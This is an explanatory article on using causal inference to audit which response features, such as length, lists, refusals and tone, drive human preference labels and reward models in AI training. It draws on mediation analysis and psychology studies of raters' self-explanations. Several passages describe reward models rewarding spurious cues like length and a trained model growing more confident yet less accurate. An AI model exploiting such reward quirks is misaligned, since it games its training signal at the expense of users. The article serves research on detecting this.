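# Causal methods for finding which features drive human preference judgments of AI responses

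## Preference comparisons and why an audit needs causal questions

Causal methods for preference data are ways to find out which properties of an AI response make people choose it over another. Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on such choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then pushes the assistant toward whatever tends to be chosen. The data record which response the person chose but not why. Accurate responses are often also long, neatly formatted and confident, so a developer can have a million of these comparisons and still not know which of those properties made people choose the responses they did.

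A rater is a person who compares responses, whether a paid professional or an ordinary user. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt plus a label showing which one the rater preferred. A feature is any describable property of a response, such as its length, its use of lists or whether it refuses the request. An audit is an attempt to find out which features cause raters to prefer a response, and whether the developer should want them to.

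### From a comparison to a trained assistant

Developers hire raters through data vendors and also collect choices from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000, with weekly batches arriving over about six weeks. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two completions and asked which is better, and the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets visitors compare anonymous models. Raters often answer on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a win or loss before training. A win means only that the rater judged one response better than the other, and both may be wrong.

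In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe a preference dataset as sampled in three steps: a prompt, then a pair of responses given that prompt, then a label given the prompt and responses. Only the label comes from the rater's judgment. The models that wrote the responses determine which features tend to occur together, such as whether longer answers also tend to be more accurate. Mistaking these patterns for facts about the raters causes a good deal of confusion.

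The next step turns labels into a score. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response, and developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))
```

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The chance that A wins depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected), which makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty is largest when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one.

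The formula is convenient but can be wrong. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score can reproduce. Raters also differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one score fitted to many people's labels reflects a particular rule for combining them, so the resulting "human preference" depends partly on who the developer sampled and how often.

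In the last step the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard objective, which is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the assistant has drifted from its starting point. Its exact solution is simple:

```
new probability of a response  ∝  old probability × exp(reward / β)
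```

The exponential matters for an audit because it can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behavior. Suppose the starting model finds two responses equally likely, and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.02, a value that Lamparth and colleagues used in one experiment, the solution favors the higher-scoring response by about 148 to 1. Actual training runs may not reach that ratio, but they should shift behavior in the same direction.

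Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the assistant itself, but it still learns from the same ambiguous labels. Preference training is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training, and AI systems supply many of the labels that people once did, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

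### Four questions about the same feature

Suppose an analyst reports that "length is rewarded". That could mean any of four things:

- Length predicts the label: longer responses win more often in the data.
- Length causes the rater's choice: the same rater would have chosen differently had the length been different.
- The reward model responds to length: its score moves when length changes.
- The trained assistant produces more length than it did before.

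Each of these questions needs its own evidence. People often conflate them because a yes to one makes the others more plausible.

It is easiest to establish that a feature predicts which response wins. Movva and colleagues automatically extracted features from seven preference datasets, then used regression to find which ones were associated with winning, controlling for the difference in word count. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusals with one 31 points lower. They add in a footnote that they cannot be sure any of these features affects the choice. For example, in the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, the likelier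 explanation was that sustainability had little to do with the prompts, so raters may have been objecting to irrelevance rather than to sustainability itself.

### How length can win without mattering

An invented example quantifies the difference between predicting a preference and causing it. Each pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate answer. Raters choose the accurate answer 90% of the time and ignore length. The accurate answer is longer in 70% of pairs.

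| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is accurate | 70% | 90% |
| Longer answer is inaccurate | 30% | 10% |
| All pairs | 100% | 66% |

Raters pick the accurate answer 90% of the time, and the accurate answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. Longer answers therefore win 66% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66), even though length has no effect on the raters' choices. The 70% depends on whatever wrote the answers, not on the raters. If the accurate answer were the longer one in only 30% of pairs, the same raters would produce a 34% win rate for longer answers, and an analyst might conclude that people prefer brevity.

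Collecting more labels does not help. Increasing the sample from 1,000 comparisons to a million reduces the standard error from about 1.5 points to about 0.05, but the estimate stays around the same misleading 66%. Frauen and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine the effect without further assumptions. In the invented case, an analyst who can measure accuracy can hold it fixed when comparing lengths. The accurate answer wins 90% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so the apparent effect of length disappears. Real audits, however, rarely have a clean measure of everything that affects preferences.

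A causal diagram shows where the trouble comes from. Each arrow means "influences".

```
model that wrote it ---> accuracy ------------------------> rater's choice
        |                                                         ^
        +--------------> length ---> perceived completeness ------+
```

Here the model that wrote the answer is a confounder, something that influences both the feature and the rater's choice and so creates a misleading association between them. A stronger model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate. Perceived completeness is a mediator, a variable on the path from the feature to the choice. Extra length may make an answer seem more thorough, which may win it the comparison. In the invented case, raters ignore length, so the path through perceived completeness has no effect and accuracy accounts for the whole 66%.

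A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, a counterfactual about length is the choice a rater would have made on the same prompt if the response had been shorter but otherwise the same. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses the terms of medical trials, treating the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Each rater has a potential label for every pair they might have seen, but the data contain only the label for the pair they did see. Inferring the other labels requires assumptions or an experiment.

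Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that experiment in *JudgmentBench*. Practicing lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written to three intended levels of quality. They chose the better document 66.9% of the time, almost the figure in the invented case, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 further comparisons between the same top-quality documents and new versions of the weaker ones, generated to be longer than the top-quality documents. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

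If these lawyers had behaved like the invented raters, the rate should have hardly moved. Two nearly identical win rates, 66% and 66.9%, can therefore have quite different causes. Distinguishing those causes required making new documents, because almost none of the original pairs had a better document that was also shorter.

The result does not prove that lawyers like length for its own sake. A longer document can contain more useful analysis, so Yang and colleagues decline to call the effect a bias. In the diagram, useful content may lie on a path from length to choice, which would make it a mediator. Whether to count that path depends on which effect the auditor wants to measure.

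### From the rater's choice to the assistant's behavior

A feature with no effect on raters can still be harmful, as an extension of the invented case shows. Suppose the reward model cannot check facts reliably, and its evidence points to the accurate answer only 80% of the time, whatever the lengths. Length is now a useful hint about accuracy. A reward model that fits the labels as well as possible will give the answer it has identified as accurate an 82% chance of winning if that answer is the longer one, but only 61% if it is the shorter. It therefore rewards length even though the raters ignored it. Worse, this improves its predictions on new pairs from the same source, so an ordinary accuracy test will not detect the problem.

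Finding out what a reward model responds to therefore requires testing the model itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school math problems, whose correct answers can be very short or hundreds of words long, and looks for cases where verbosity alone makes the model prefer a wrong answer. Another approach is to change the labels used to train the model. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 Arena comparisons where people had tended to pick an unsafe response over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the right response on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety items, compared with 25% for random guessing. Training with 1,000 labels swapped raised this to 46.2%.

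Results from models can't be assumed to hold for people. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' choices with those of four automated judges (language models that a developer prompts or trains to pick the better response) on the same 12,249 pairs of scientific answers. When one response's lead in citation count grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being chosen fell by 3.5 points among the researchers and by 12.8 points for the judge Skywork. Two of the other judges strongly favored longer responses, while the researchers showed no significant preference for longer or shorter ones. These associations don't establish what caused anyone's choice, but they are reason enough not to substitute a judge for a person when the question is about people.

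The assistant's behavior can also differ from what the reward for a single feature would predict. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model after subtracting a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. Responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly, although its multiple-choice scores held steady. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Someone who saw only the finished assistant might conclude that raters reward confidence, when the immediate cause was the penalty added to control length.

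### The order of an audit

These distinctions suggest an order of work, in which each step supplies something the next one needs.

1. Define the effect. "Does length matter?" has one answer if the extra words may bring extra content and another if they may not.
2. List candidate features. Regression on existing comparisons is cheap and can turn up features nobody had thought of. Asking raters for their reasons helps less than one would expect, because people are poor at describing why they chose.
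3. Test the candidates by intervention. Change the feature, show the altered responses to raters, and see whether their choices move.
4. Trace how the effect works. A long answer that wins by seeming complete calls for a different remedy from one that wins by being complete.
5. Judge whether the feature is spurious, meaning that it raises ratings without adding to the quality the developer wanted them to measure. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone cannot fully settle this, so the auditor needs outside evidence of quality, such as fact-checking.
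6. Check what training does with the feature, in the reward model and then in the assistant. Features that failed to move raters belong in this check as well, since a reward model can pick them up from the labels regardless.

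## Choosing which effect to measure

To measure the effect of a feature, an auditor has to decide what else may change along with it. Suppose a developer adds lists to a response. A rater may find the response easier to scan and may also think it covers more. The auditor can count both changes as the effect of lists, or only the first. In the example below, the effect ranges from 10 to 26 percentage points depending on this choice, with the same raters throughout.

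Epidemiologists developed most of the vocabulary for direct and indirect effects. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) illustrates the distinction with an imagined trial in which quitting smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. The problem is to determine how much of the protection against heart attacks does not come from the reduction in high blood pressure. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) answers this formally, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) introduced the names that most people now use for these effects.

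### The total effect

Let L be 1 if a response has lists and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be 1 if the rater finds the response complete, and let Y be 1 if the rater chooses it over a fixed competing response. Y(1) is the choice the rater would make if the response had lists, and Y(0) is the choice without them. C(1) and C(0) are the rater's judgments of completeness in the same two cases. E[ ] means the average over all raters and responses in the audit.

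In this invented example, adding lists raises the chance that a rater finds the response complete from 0.40 to 0.70. The chance that the rater chooses the response depends on both lists and completeness:

| | Seems incomplete | Seems complete |
|---|---|---|
| No lists | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Lists | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Assume that these are causal quantities, so that each cell gives the win rate an auditor would see after setting both lists and completeness by hand. Real data rarely come so clean. The total effect compares the two win rates when completeness is free to follow the lists:

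```
with lists:     0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.73
without lists:  0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.47

total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 0.73 − 0.47 = 0.26
```

An experiment that randomly shows raters the response with or without lists estimates this effect directly, without measuring completeness. This effect is what an auditor needs to answer the simplest audit question, whether raters would choose the response more often if it had lists. It is also the most directly relevant to training, which uses only the record of which response won.

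The total effect depends on the raters' current habits. If a developer taught raters to check coverage point by point, lists might stop making responses seem more complete, and the 0.26 would shrink. Pearl makes a similar point with a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect depends on how likely the women would be to become pregnant without it. Its direct biological effect doesn't depend on this, so it transfers better from one population to another.

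### Holding completeness fixed

A controlled direct effect is the effect of lists when completeness has the same value for everyone. Writing Y(l, c) for the choice when lists are set to l and completeness to c:

```
CDE(c) = E[Y(1, c)] − E[Y(0, c)]

seems incomplete:  0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10
seems complete:    0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20
```

The two numbers differ because lists help a response more when the rater already thinks it is complete. A list may make both good coverage and gaps easier to see, but the figures aren't enough to confirm this explanation. This interaction remains after converting the percentages to Bradley–Terry scores, so it isn't an artifact of working in percentages. On that scale, lists add about 0.42 points to a response that seems incomplete and 1.12 points to one that seems complete.

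Pearl calls this kind of effect prescriptive because it suits someone who plans to set the mediator. In his example, a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs to know the drug's effect with aspirin and its effect without. Similarly, a developer who is about to fix every incomplete answer should look at the 0.20, which is the effect lists would still have on raters after the fix. The fix would remove only 0.06 of the original 0.26, or 23%, a share that VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, calls the proportion eliminated. He thinks controlled direct effects are often more relevant to policy than the natural effects described next.

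Richardson and Rotnitzky stress that a controlled direct effect has no meaning unless the analyst can describe a well-defined intervention on the mediator. Perceived completeness is far harder to set than word count because it exists in the rater's head. An auditor could add the missing content or tell raters that an expert had checked the answer for gaps, and these two interventions might affect choices quite differently even if both made the response seem complete.

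### Splitting the total effect

The natural direct effect lets completeness vary from rater to rater, but keeps each rater's impression where it would have been without lists:

```
NDE = E[Y(1, C(0))] − E[Y(0, C(0))]
    = (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.85) − 0.47
    = 0.61 − 0.47 = 0.14
```

Pearl shows that in simple cases like this one, the natural direct effect is a weighted average of the controlled direct effects. The weights here are the 60% of raters who would have found the plain version incomplete and the 40% who would have found it complete, so the effect is again 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.14.

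The natural direct effect measures how much of the lists' advantage would remain if lists stopped making responses seem more complete. In Pearl's example, a manufacturer wants to stop a drug from causing headaches and needs to know whether the drug will still work. Patients would still take aspirin for other headaches, so the manufacturer can't assume that everyone takes aspirin or that nobody does. Similarly, some responses without lists already seem complete.

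"Direct" only means that the effect doesn't pass through the mediator the auditor named. The 0.14 may include the effects of easier scanning, a more professional look, or anything else that lists add, so it can't be read as a preference for bullet points themselves.

What remains of the total is the natural indirect effect, the part that comes from lists changing the impression of completeness:

```
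NIE = E[Y(1, C(1))] − E[Y(1, C(0))]
    = 0.73 − 0.61 = 0.12
```

This calculation keeps the lists in place and changes only the impression. An auditor could also start from the response without lists and ask how much it would gain if raters found it as complete as the version with lists. That gain is E[Y(0, C(1))] − E[Y(0, C(0))], or 0.56 − 0.47 = 0.09. The first calculation gives a larger number because a favorable impression of completeness raises expected Y by 0.40 for a response with lists (0.85 − 0.45) but by only 0.30 for one without (0.65 − 0.35). Lists create that impression in an extra 30% of cases, so the two effects are 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

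The name "natural indirect effect" is used for two different quantities, which are 0.12 under VanderWeele's definition and 0.09 under Pearl's. Robins and Greenland had avoided this clash by calling the 0.14 a "pure" direct effect and the 0.12 a "total" indirect effect. Adding Pearl's direct and indirect effects (0.14 and 0.09) gives 0.23, which is 0.03 less than the total effect. A report should therefore print the formula next to the number.

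*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) divides the total effect into four parts, which accounts for the missing 0.03. The interaction is the difference between the two controlled direct effects, 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10.

| Piece | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lists alone, on a response that seems incomplete | 0.45 − 0.35 | 0.10 |
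| Interaction with completeness that raters would have seen anyway | 0.10 × 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Interaction with completeness that the lists suggested | 0.10 × 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Completeness that the lists suggested, without help from the lists | 0.30 × 0.30 | 0.09 |

The first two pieces add up to the natural direct effect of 0.14. The last piece is Pearl's indirect effect, and adding the 0.03 to it gives VanderWeele's. The 0.03 requires both the lists and the impression they create, so whether to count it as indirect is a matter of convention. A piece of this kind can also make up the entire effect. Ikram and VanderWeele give the example of clownfish, which are all born male. One fish in the group turns female, and offspring need both that female and a male. The group of males has no direct effect on offspring, and the female could not produce any alone, yet the total effect is not zero.

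Nobody has found a useful "controlled indirect effect" to complete the set. The obvious candidate keeps lists fixed and switches completeness from 0 to 1, which raises the win rate by 0.30 in a response without lists. But this contrast measures how much raters care about completeness, regardless of whether lists affect completeness. As Rockwell, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*, such a contrast can be large even when the treatment has no influence on the mediator.

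Natural effects depend on Y(1, C(0)), the outcome for a rater who reads the version with lists while holding the impression that the version without them would have left. No experiment can put a person in that state. Robins and Greenland showed that even giving every subject both treatments in random order can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The multiplication that produced 0.61 above relies on one such assumption.

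Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) get around this by splitting the treatment itself into components. A list might consist of a visual layout, which affects how easily a rater can scan the text, and an itemized count of points, which affects how complete the text seems. If each component worked through only one route, an auditor could change one and leave the other alone. Raters could read the resulting text, so an experiment could answer the question. It is unclear, however, whether the components of a list can be separated this cleanly.

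### When the treatment is a piece of text

All of this notation assumes that "the response with lists" refers to one thing. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), a paper on estimating how language affects readers, states this as the assumption that the treatment has no hidden versions. A drug trial comes close to meeting it by giving everyone the same pill, but text often doesn't.

"More helpful" is an especially ambiguous treatment. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that they could measure what reward models respond to. They note that an instruction to make a response more helpful and an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information or clarification change different attributes. The same ambiguity would affect an experiment on people. Suppose some rewrites add a worked example, which raises the win rate by 15 points,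 and others add a warning, which lowers it by 5. With the same raters and the same preferences, the measured effect of "helpfulness" is 5 points if the two kinds of rewrite are equally common and 11 if there are four examples for every warning. The instruction to the rewriter in effect defines the treatment, so an auditor should publish it with the result.

Some responses have no sensible value of the feature. Reber and colleagues found this when they changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes. After two rewrites, the question asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". An auditor would learn little about negative sentiment from a rater who disliked that sentence. Reber and colleagues therefore used only datasets where the feature made sense throughout, which also limits the responses that the conclusion covers.

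A feature can be perfectly clear and still be unable to vary alone. More detail requires more words. An auditor who wants the effect of detail has at least two options:

- Let the length grow. The result is the effect of detail together with the words needed to express it.
- Keep the word count fixed. Something else must then come out to make room, and the result depends on whether the editor cut filler or a useful caveat.

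The effect of detail can be measured by letting length increase with detail or by holding length fixed, and neither measure is more correct than the other. (Padding a response without adding detail measures the effect of length, which is a different feature.) A developer deciding whether to ask for more detailed answers probably wants the first measure, while one working under a strict length limit wants the second. Length-controlled win rates, which adjust comparisons between models for response length, involve the same choice even when nobody states it.

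Existing text may not contain the comparison an auditor needs. Positivity requires that every value of the feature occurs among otherwise similar responses, but very detailed answers in very few words are scarce. In the original legal pairs in *JudgmentBench*, the better document was rarely the shorter one. The same problem can arise when machine learning software condenses each text into numbers to find similar texts. If those numbers also encode the treatment, the lack of overlap can bias the comparison, according to work cited in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026).

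*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) illustrates the problem of entangled features with false claims that tend to appear alongside inflammatory language. An estimate of how readers react to the falsehoods may include some of their reaction to the tone, so a developer relying on it won't know which of the two to address. The paper proposes estimating the effect of the chosen language alone, averaged over all the ways the rest of the text could vary. This effect is clearly defined, but the estimate is only as good as the analyst's model of the rest of the text.

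Another choice is whether to measure the effect of an attribute as the analyst labels it or as the reader perceives it, a distinction drawn in *The Confounder Trap*. The two should nearly always agree for lists, since anyone can see bullet points, but they may not for a confident tone. A classifier might label a sentence confident when the rater finds it merely polite, and the effect of the label is then a poor guide to the effect of perceived confidence.

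### Adding a feature and removing it

The 0.26 is an average, so it doesn't show which responses benefit from lists. Suppose 80% of the responses in the audit already have lists, mostly because the prompts asked for instructions or options, and the lists raise their win rate by 0.35. The other 20% are condolences and casual conversation, where adding lists would lower the win rate by 0.10. The average is still 0.80 × 0.35 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.26.

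Statisticians call the 0.35 the average effect on the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L = 1], and the −0.10 the average effect on the untreated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L = 0], where L is 1 if the original response had lists and 0 if it didn't. A developer who saw only the 0.26 might tell the assistant to use lists everywhere, but this would change only the responses that didn't already have lists, which lists make worse on average.

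Reber and colleagues found that the two averages can differ substantially for reward models, and they suggest that human preferences may be asymmetric too. For a single response with everything else fixed, the effect of removing lists is by definition the effect of adding them with the sign reversed, so differences between the averages come from the kinds of responses that have the feature to begin with.

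Actual edits add another asymmetry because they don't reverse cleanly. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a response apologized for not understanding the term "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. When told to make the sentiment positive, the rewriter explained what Task Rabbit was. When told to make it negative again, it kept the explanation. A reward model scored the three versions 0.077, 0.108 and 0.094, so comparing the first two would count the benefit of answering the question as an effect of positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the second version with the third, since both have been through the rewriter.

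### Matching the effect to the purpose

The total effect is the sensible place to start because it needs the fewest assumptions, provided the auditor specifies which responses it averages over. Controlled direct effects are worth estimating when the developer can change the mediator. Natural effects are better for explaining a result than for predicting what a new policy would do, unless that policy would stop the feature from affecting the mediator. The last column gives the answers from the lists example.

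| Purpose of the audit | Effect to measure | Lists example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether lists win more choices overall | Total effect | 0.26 |
| Decide whether to remove lists where they now appear | Average effect on the treated | 0.35 |
| Decide whether to add lists where there are none | Average effect on the untreated | −0.10 |
| Learn whether lists would still win if every response seemed complete | Controlled direct effect, complete | 0.20 |
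| Learn what advantage would remain if lists no longer suggested completeness | Natural direct effect | 0.14 |
| Learn how much of the advantage comes from suggesting completeness | Natural indirect effect, with its formula | 0.12 or 0.09 |

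## What raters' own explanations reveal

The easiest way to find out why raters prefer a response is to ask them, and an audit would need little else if their answers were accurate. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own judgments for about fifty years, and have found that their accuracy depends a good deal on what people are asked to explain.

### Plausible reasons and actual causes

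Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually can't observe the processes behind their own judgments. When asked why they chose something, they infer plausible causes and report those. Their answer may still be right, but only if the actual cause is one that people would expect.

In one demonstration, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. People also report causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, and some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the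 impact.

People can even reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent and appearance irritating, and said these had made them dislike him. Both were essentially the same in the two versions, so the dislike must have come first. A rater who dislikes a response's tone and then complains about its accuracy could be making the same mistake.

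In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants rated a job applicant after reading her file. The experimenters had varied five facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so they could calculate how much each fact affected the ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the influence that participants reported correlated 0.94 with the actual effects. The correlation was −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. People who never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would affect them did about as well in every case. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

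An auditor can use this test too. If raters say they chose responses for their accuracy, and people who haven't seen the responses guess that accuracy was the reason, the raters may only be repeating a common theory of what makes a response good.

Each of those correlations rests on five facts, so the ones near zero are very imprecise, and critics later disputed the statistical tests. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people can never explain themselves accurately.

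### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested raters' explanations of their choices between AI responses using choice blindness, a technique psychologists first tried with photographs of faces. The experimenter presents the option a person rejected as the one they chose, then asks why they chose it. In the original experiment, participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time.

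Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After each of ten choices, Wu showed them one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. In four of the ten cases, Wu swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

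Language models then compared each justification with both responses to see which one it described, and a manual check followed.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fits the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| A reason too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

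One participant had chosen a response about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". This praise can't explain the original choice, because it was for content found only in the rejected response. Of the 111 justifications that fit one response or the other, 42 (38%) fit the rejected one. The classification is somewhat uncertain, since a second round of review reclassified 13 justifications that had first counted as fitting the rejected response.

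This doesn't mean 38% of ordinary justifications are false. When the page shows the response the person really chose, a true reason and an invented one can look the same. Wu found that justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so an auditor can't use length or writing time to filter out invented reasons.

The 91% probably overstates how often people failed to notice. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said the response wasn't the one they had selected. Some may have noticed but assumed the website had made an error. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

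The experiment also reveals little about the original choices. Participants saw both responses when they chose, and the swap came afterwards. No participant judged the same pair twice, so Wu couldn't check whether the preferences were stable. A person may have good reasons for preferring one unfamiliar paragraph and still forget which one they chose. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

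Wu combines these results with a separate experiment on corrupted training labels and concludes more broadly that raters construct their preferences as they answer. The swaps alone support a narrower conclusion, that a fluent justification is weak evidence of what caused a choice. In ordinary data collection, the label would still record the response the rater picked, even if the explanation was wrong.

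### Comparing reported weights with recovered ones

Policy capturing, a method from research on judgment, uses many cases, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of a single choice. A person judges the cases, and the researcher uses regression to estimate how much weight the person gives to each piece of information. The researcher also asks the person to state these weights and compares them with the estimates.

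The underlying theory is the lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that people often have to judge something they can't observe, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues they can, such as today's temperature. A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it relates to the thing being judged, and its utilization is how strongly it relates to the person's judgment. In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to ten clinical psychologists, who each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

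For AI responses, the thing being judged might be accuracy, and the cues might include length, citations and a confident tone. A cue with high utilization and low validity is a good candidate for a spurious feature. The regression for one rater looks like this:

```
rating = constant + b1 × length + b2 × accuracy + b3 × lists + error
```

Suppose a rater's estimated weights are 6 for length (b1), 3 for accuracy (b2) and 1 for lists (b3), with each cue measured in standard deviations. Length then accounts for 60% of the total weight. But when asked to divide 100 points of importance among the three cues, the rater gives 10 to length, 80 to accuracy and 10 to lists.

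This looks like poor self-knowledge, but there are other possible explanations. The rater may have applied the weights inconsistently. Longer responses may usually have been more accurate, which would make it hard for the regression to separate the effects of length and accuracy. Or the analyst's measure of accuracy may be so crude that the regression attributes to length what was really the effect of accuracy the rater noticed and the analyst missed. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes tests like this as two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person, and either can fail.

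People may later fail to recognize a policy they stated themselves. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had derived statistically from their decisions.

The strongest evidence for self-reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes of each option listed in a table. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights participants reported and those recovered from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of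 films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights correctly. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something about their choices that observers could not infer, which is the standard Nisbett and Wilson set.

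The setting may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. In the later studies, participants saw every attribute named in a table, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers had no such list, and few people would think of position as a reason to prefer one pair of stockings over another. Raters comparing two AI responses are somewhere in between, because they can see when one is longer but nothing prompts them to treat length as an attribute. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of less explicit attributes.

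### Stated priorities and actual ratings in PRISM

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison for AI responses using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then had conversations with AI models, with a median of six per participant. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses and 1,396 participants.

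Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response. Seven were text proxies, meaning rough stand-ins for the qualities in the survey. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words. The other five were features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length and lists. They then fitted this model:

```
rating = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature)
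         + model effect + position effect + error
```

The conversation effect removes whatever the competing responses have in common, such as the prompt and how generous the participant is. The model effect removes the average advantage of the AI model that wrote the response, and the position effect removes any advantage from where the response appeared on the screen.

Length had the largest weight. One extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, holding the other features fixed. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" with 2.14 fewer. The median response was 57 words long, so the length result may not apply to the much longer answers that assistants now write.

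Later in each conversation, participants compared two responses from the same model, and the weights were much smaller:

| Feature | Different models, first turn | Same model, later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 1.84 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 1.12 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | −0.81 |

Chen and colleagues report the drop but don't explain it. Confounding is one possible cause. The model effect removes only a model's average advantage, so a model that writes longer and better answers to certain prompts can still make length look valuable. Comparing two responses from one model removes much of this problem. If confounding were the only cause, about two thirds of the original length weight would have been misleading.

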